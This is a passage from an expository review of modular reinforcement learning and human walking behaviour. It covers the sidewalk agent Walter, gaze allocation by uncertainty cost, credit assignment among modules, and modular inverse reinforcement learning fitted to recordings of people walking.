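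Staples tested it in a simulated world where the agent has to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. The two single networks were about the same size as the modular one. One of them was recurrent, meaning that it had a memory of earlier steps. After training with six random seeds, the average total rewards per episode were:

| Agent | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Insect-inspired modules | −2,799 | 964 |
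| Single recurrent network | −3,778 | 628 |
| Single network without memory | −4,728 | 772 |

The modular agent had the best average score but also the largest spread. None of the agents learned the task well. Food is worth only 10, while each step within 2.5 units of the predator carries a penalty of at least 26, so a score of −2,799 corresponds to roughly 100 steps that close. An earlier experiment with three seeds gave the same ranking but very different scores, from −515 for the modular agent to −2,880 for the network without memory. The results favour specialised parts, but they don't test separate rewards, because no part had its own reward.

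Modules lost their advantage over a single agent in a simulated recycling plant once researchers made the task easier. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) compared one agent that ran the whole plant with two specialists. One specialist chose between two settings for the sorting machine, and the other chose among 11 options for pressing the sorted material into bales. The single agent chose among all 22 combinations and received the sum of the two rewards. The specialists never competed for an action because they controlled different machines, so the experiment tests specialisation but not arbitration.

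At first, the agents could choose impossible actions, such as using a press that was already busy, which wasted a step. The specialists did better than the single agent, but all of them had negative scores. When the researchers removed the impossible actions, all agents improved greatly and the single agent finished slightly ahead.

Maus and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 steps, so the two specialists together got twice as much training. They used only one random seed for training, so the small final difference could be chance. In both conditions, every learned agent did worse than a simple hand-written rule that set the sorting machine for the most common material and emptied the fullest container whenever a press was free.

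## Whether people act like a sum of modules

A person walking down a busy sidewalk also has to pursue several goals with one body. Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe, Nathan Sprague, Constantin Rothkopf and their colleagues argue that people handle such situations with a few small modules, each with its own reward and its own representation of the scene. *A Hierarchical Modular Architecture for Embodied Cognition* (Ballard, Kit and colleagues, 2013) estimates that about four can be active at once, based on research on working memory. A driver might have one module for staying in lane, one for pedestrians and one for other traffic. A higher-level process swaps modules in and out as circumstances change, and the sum of the active modules' values determines the action.

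### The sidewalk task

The group's standard test is a walk along a sidewalk strewn with obstacles and litter. Sprague, Ballard and Robinson, in *Modeling Embodied Visual Behaviors*, built a virtual human called Walter to perform it with three modules:

| Module | What it observes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk | distance from the centre line and angle to it | 1 for each step on the sidewalk |
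| Obstacles | distance and angle to the nearest obstacle | 4 for each step without a collision |
| Litter | distance and angle to the nearest piece | 2 for each piece collected |

Every 300 milliseconds, Walter turns 15 degrees left, turns 15 degrees right or goes straight, whichever has the largest sum of Q-values across its modules. The modules learn these values with Sarsa, as in GM-Sarsa.

### Looking where uncertainty costs most

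Walter's modules also compete for control of his gaze. People see fine detail only in a small area around where they are looking, and their eyes usually rest on one point for about 200 to 300 milliseconds. The model therefore lets only one module take a new measurement at each step. Each of the others estimates how its objects have moved relative to Walter, and its estimates grow more uncertain until that module measures again.

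Adding Q-values doesn't settle where to look, because a glance changes nothing in the world and earns no reward itself. Sprague and Ballard, in *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization*, instead calculate what each module's uncertainty costs the whole agent. For module b, the cost is

E[max (Q_b(s_b,a) + R(a))] − max (E[Q_b(s_b,a)] + R(a))

Here R(a) is the sum of the other modules' expected values for action a, and E averages over the states that module b might be in. The first term is the value of looking before choosing an action, and the second is the value of choosing without looking. The agent uses its eyes for the module with the largest difference between the two terms.

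Suppose the obstacle module can't tell whether an obstacle is straight ahead or safely to one side, and both are equally likely:

| | Go straight | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle module, if the obstacle is ahead | 0 | 8 |
| Obstacle module, if it is to one side | 8 | 8 |
| Other two modules together | 5 | 2 |

If Walter doesn't look, going straight is worth 4 + 5 = 9 on average and turning is worth 8 + 2 = 10, so he turns. If he looks, he can turn when the obstacle is ahead, for 10, and go straight when it isn't, for 13. The average is then 11.5, so the uncertainty lowers his expected value by 1.5. A module may be much less certain than this without lowering the expected value at all, if Walter would choose the same action whatever he saw.

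Sprague and Ballard compared this rule with giving each module a look in turn and with choosing a module at random. The rule earned the most reward over 500 simulated 20-second walks per condition. Its reward was 3.6% higher than that from taking turns, when both were measured from the reward for purely random steps. They estimate that an agent taking turns would lose about 370 units of reward in an hour, equivalent to 92 extra collisions. The advantage shrank when the researchers blocked a third or two thirds of the looks, perhaps because the Q-values are calculated as if every module's state were always known.

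### Where people look

Sprague and colleagues then had six people walk Walter's route in a headset that tracked their eyes, though three of them walked only the sidewalk section. More than 95% of their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point, could be explained as gathering information for a current task. A standard model, which predicts that people look at the most visually striking parts of a scene, did poorly. At least one of its top five points fell on the object the person was looking at in only eight of 18 sampled frames.

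Three people on the sidewalk section divided their looks among obstacles, litter and sidewalk in roughly the same proportions as Walter did. This is weak evidence for the cost rule, because the researchers chose Walter's rewards to match human data, although they used only coarse values. They acknowledge that other rules, such as looking at the nearest object, could also explain the results.

Later observations support the idea that the task affects where people look, but not necessarily the idea that control is divided into modules. Ballard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked at distractors, including an upside-down cow, while waiting to start but almost completely ignored them once they were walking. In another experiment, litter and obstacles had the same shape and differed only in colour. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied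 visuomotor behavior*, report that people looked at the centre of an object they wanted to pick up but at the edges of one they wanted to avoid. They interpret this as a sign of two separate modules, but a single controller would also need to know where an obstacle ends to get round it.

The 95% figure also doesn't hold everywhere. Tong, Zohar and Hayhoe, in *Control of gaze while walking* (2017), examined Sprague's model with people who crossed a virtual room containing a path, targets and obstacles. According to *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (2018), which reuses their data, close to half of the fixations fell on something other than these. Those fixations may have served tasks that the three modules leave out.

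People can also use peripheral vision and memory to keep track of an object without looking straight at it (*Gaze when walking to grasp an object in the presence of obstacles*, 2025). In *Target position and avoidance margin effects on path planning in obstacle avoidance* (2021), walkers almost stopped looking at the path and the space around an obstacle over the last fifth of their route, possibly because peripheral vision was enough. Walter's modules get no new information between looks, so the model may overestimate how often people need to look.

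*Models of gaze control for manipulation tasks* fits three gaze rules to the same recordings. One selects the look that most reduces uncertainty about position. To distinguish this rule from Sprague's, an experiment has to vary both the uncertainty and what is at stake. *Adaptive Gaze Strategies to Reduce Environmental Uncertainty During a Sequential Visuomotor Behaviour* (2018) did this with people who stepped onto three targets. Under Sprague's cost rule, an uncertain target should attract more extra looks when accurate steps matter than when they don't. If only uncertainty counts, the importance of accuracy should make no difference.

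### Dividing one reward among the modules

Walter's modules each receive their own reward, but an animal's brain may get only one overall signal of how well things are going. If a walker collects litter while brushing against an obstacle, the total doesn't show which module earned what. Rothkopf and Ballard let each module learn an estimate of its own share, r̂ᵢ, for each of its states and actions. After every step, the agent receives a total reward G, and each active module updates its estimate:

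r̂ᵢ ← (1 − β) r̂ᵢ + β (G − Σ r̂ⱼ)

The sum runs over the other active modules, so the last bracket is the total minus their estimated shares. β, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Suppose three modules' estimates are 5, 4 and 4, but the total is 10. The first module's remainder is 10 − 8 = 2. With β at 0.1, its estimate falls to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, and the other two fall to 3.7. Each module's estimate then replaces the reward in its Sarsa update.

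The method works because the combination of active modules changes. If the same modules were always active, it would determine only the sum of their estimates, not each module's share. For example, suppose the litter and sidewalk modules earn 5 together, litter and obstacles earn 7, and sidewalk and obstacles earn 6. The only shares consistent with all three totals are 3 for litter, 2 for the sidewalk and 4 for obstacles.

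With a fixed β, a module's accurate estimate can become less accurate when the module is paired with others whose estimates are still poor. A better version sets each module's β according to its share of the total uncertainty, measured as variance. If two modules have variances of 9 and 1 and there is no other noise, the first makes 90% of the correction and the second 10%.

Rothkopf and Ballard tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with 15 kinds of food and five kinds of predator. Each 50-step episode included three of the foods and one of the predators. The estimates approached the true rewards when β was between 0.01 and 0.2, but did not settle during the experiment when β was 0.5. The version based on uncertainty learned fastest. In the sidewalk task, two or three modules were active in each 325-step episode. After 1,000 episodes, the agent had learned rewards close to the true ones, which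 this time were 4 for litter, 1 for avoiding a collision and 0.8 for staying on the sidewalk.

The simulations show that modules can learn from a single reward, but the method assumes that the total is a sum and that every module can access the sum of the others' estimates. *Learning and Coordinating Repertoires of Behaviors with Common Reward* (2013) extends the method to learning which modules to activate. The simulations don't show whether people learn this way. Dam, Kording and Wei studied a related problem in *Credit Assignment during Movement Reinforcement Learning* (2013) by paying people for hand movements without showing them the desired movement. But the curvature and direction of a reach are two features of one action, not two goals. Some brains may avoid part of the problem by having more than one reward signal. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers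 in songbirds* (2018) reports separate signals for learning where to be and learning to sing.

### Inferring a person's weights from a path

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. The modular version assumes that the researcher already knows what each module is rewarded for and needs to find only its weight. As Humphrys did when he tested reward strengths, the researcher can calculate the Q-values once, for a reward of 1, and then multiply them by different weights wᵢ to find the weights that best fit the person's choices.

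People don't always choose the highest-valued action, so the method gives every action a probability that rises with its summed value, V(a) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(s,a):

P(a) = exp(V(a)) / Σ exp(V(b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b. The best weights are those that give the whole observed path the highest probability. For example, at a fork, left might score 4 points higher than right in the litter module and 4 points lower in the sidewalk module. If the litter module has weight w and the sidewalk module 1 − w, left is ahead by 4w − 4(1 − w) = 8w − 4. A person who goes left 88% of the time behaves as if left were ahead by 2, so w is 0.75.

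*Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior* (Rothkopf and Ballard, 2013) tested the idea on a simulated walker. Its three modules had 121 states each, or 363 in total, whereas a single learner without modules would have needed 121³, about 1.8 million. The weights added up to 1, and the typical error in recovering them was below 0.15 for almost every combination. The method worked even when walks with the same weights followed very different paths, as they did when avoiding obstacles had most of the weight. Its estimates were poor with fewer than about 20 objects, because the walker then visited too few of a module's states.

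The formula they print also differs from the one above because it has a separate denominator for each module, which means each module must predict every step by itself. The formula in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* has a single denominator, as a sum of modules requires.

No people took part in the 2013 test. The simulated walker added up the values of exactly the three modules that the method assumed, so the results show that the method can find the weights if people work this way, but they can't show whether people do.

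### Twenty-five people in a virtual room

Ruohan Zhang, Hayhoe and colleagues applied the method to people in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, using recordings of 25 students walking across a virtual room. The room measured 8.5 by 7.3 metres and contained 12 targets, 12 obstacles and a curved path. The students crossed it four times under each of four instructions: follow the path, follow it and avoid obstacles, follow it and collect targets, or do all three. They earned no money, but when targets were relevant to the task they heard a fanfare for hitting one, and when obstacles were relevant they heard a buzzer for hitting one.

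In this model, an object at distance d is worth rγᵈ, where r is the module's reward and γ its discount factor. The walker adds up these values for all objects, with obstacles counting as negative, and chooses among 16 directions. The researchers estimated each module's r and γ from three of a person's walks and used them to predict the fourth, where the objects and the path were in new positions.

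The weights changed sensibly with the instructions. Obstacles counted for more when people had been told to avoid them, though people steered round them to some extent anyway. The researchers also predicted the weights for the full task by combining those from the two tasks with only obstacles or only targets. The averages over all 25 people were:

| | Targets | Obstacles | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
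| Reward, predicted | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
| Reward, estimated from the full task | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |
| Discount factor, predicted | 0.773 | 0.689 | 0.928 |
| Discount factor, estimated from the full task | 0.768 | 0.679 | 0.936 |

This agreement is the best behavioural evidence for reusable modules in these studies, because people could have changed their priorities when they had to do everything at once. But averages can agree even if individuals change in opposite directions. Also, only the modules that mattered to the task were stable, and everyone did the tasks in the same order.

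Zhang and colleagues also measured the average angle between the direction each model chose and the one the person took. A model that picked directions at random would be off by 90 degrees on average:

| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, all values estimated | 17.9° | 27.4° | 27.0° | 27.7° |
| Modules, equal rewards for relevant goals | 17.7° | 27.7° | 30.0° | 29.8° |
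| Modules, discount factor 0.99 | 18.2° | 27.6° | 28.6° | 31.6° |
| Modules, discount factor 0.5 | 21.5° | 36.0° | 34.2° | 39.1° |
| Modules, discount factor 0.1 | 31.7° | 39.4° | 36.2° | 41.4° |
| Monolithic model | 53.9° | 53.4° | 59.9° | 51.1° |

The full model did best when people collected targets, but two simpler models did about as well in the other two tasks. One gave all relevant goals the same reward, so most of its accuracy came from identifying those goals and estimating how quickly their influence faded with distance. Estimating how much each goal mattered improved the predictions by at most 3 degrees. The full model also came closest to the number of targets and obstacles that people hit, while the model with a fixed discount factor of 0.99 did badly on this measure.

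### Whether a single learner would fit as well

The monolithic model's large errors are weak evidence about whether the brain has a single learner. The model had to infer one reward function for a huge combined state space from a few walks of about 100 steps each, with a fixed discount factor, while a person has had a lifetime to learn how to walk around things. The comparison does show that the modular description needs less data, which is useful to researchers.

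If the modules met the conditions for an exact sum, a monolithic learner could produce the same walks as a modular one, and no recording of a person's path could distinguish them. A good fit therefore supports the idea that people trade goals off roughly by adding their values, but not that their brains store a separate value for each goal.

The two accounts differ where the modules' values are only approximations. Zhang and colleagues' modules are egocentric, because each computes its object's value as if the walker will go straight to it. With the estimated discount factor for targets, about 0.77, summing such modules' values would favor waiting in the middle of the three-corridor example, whereas a person would presumably walk to one of the goals. The walker in the model can't stand still, so the experiment doesn't test this prediction, but researchers could arrange targets so that the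 first step with the highest summed value differs from the first step of the best route.

The experiment also doesn't test whether people add values or use another arbiter. Zhang and colleagues assumed a sum and say that other mechanisms might explain the data better. Under a winner-take-all rule such as W-learning, people would head exactly in the direction that one module values most, while a sum allows compromise directions. Fitting both rules to the same walks would be a simple next step.

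The researchers chose the three modules themselves, and they say this choice may account for part of the remaining error. *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* (2025) explains human navigation with a single learner whose reward is a weighted sum of features. It starts from people's tendency to keep moving in the direction they first took, even when another route is just as good. Modules for targets, obstacles and a path don't explain this tendency. A researcher could add a module for keeping direction, but adding one for every new habit would make the theory hard to refute.

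The estimates are also less certain than they look, because a larger reward can make up for a lower discount factor. At three distance units, an object with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8 is worth 0.8³ = 0.51, and so is an object with a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.635. Telling them apart requires data from other distances, such as one unit, where they are worth 0.80 and 1.27, or six, where they are worth 0.26 and 0.13. Zhang and colleagues think people mostly decide when an object is 1 to 2 metres away, a narrow range for separating reward from discount factor. In simulated walks, the method could recover both with enough data, but each estimate for a person came from only about 300 steps.

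The discount factors may not measure impatience either. A distant obstacle matters little to a walker who has plenty of time to turn, and a monolithic agent with a high discount factor would also ignore it for now. The low discount factor estimated for obstacles could therefore reflect how easily people can avoid them later.

### Looking for separate values in the brain

Brain recordings could distinguish a monolithic learner from separate modules even where behaviour can't. Suppose a step brings an unexpected gain of 5 for one goal and an unexpected loss of 5 for another. A monolithic learner has no prediction error, because the total reward is what it expected. Separate modules have errors of +5 and −5, which should appear in the recordings as two distinct signals.

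The closest evidence comes from a 2009 experiment by Samuel Gershman, Bijan Pesaran and Nathaniel Daw, which Rothkopf and Ballard cite in support of their model. People made choices with both hands at once and received a separate reward for each hand. A model with separate values for the two hands explained their choices better than one with a single value for each pair of movements. Activity in brain areas involved in reward learning also reflected the separate values. This is good evidence that people can split a learning problem when the feedback is split. But each hand could carry out its own choice, so people didn't have to resolve a conflict between the two sets of values.

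A 2004 brain imaging study cited by Zhang and colleagues suggests that different circuits between the cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, predict rewards over different time scales. This makes it plausible that one brain uses several discount factors, but it doesn't show that each one belongs to a separate goal, such as avoiding obstacles or following a path.

Other comparisons with animals concern modules that perform different functions within a single task rather than pursue separate rewards. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024), networks with specialised parts for functions such as estimating position and controlling movement adapted immediately to new versions of a navigation task, as macaques do. Less specialised networks adapted less well. A direct test of Ballard and colleagues' claim would need goals that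 compete for the same movement, and the experimenter would need to change one reward at a time while recording the brain's response to each.
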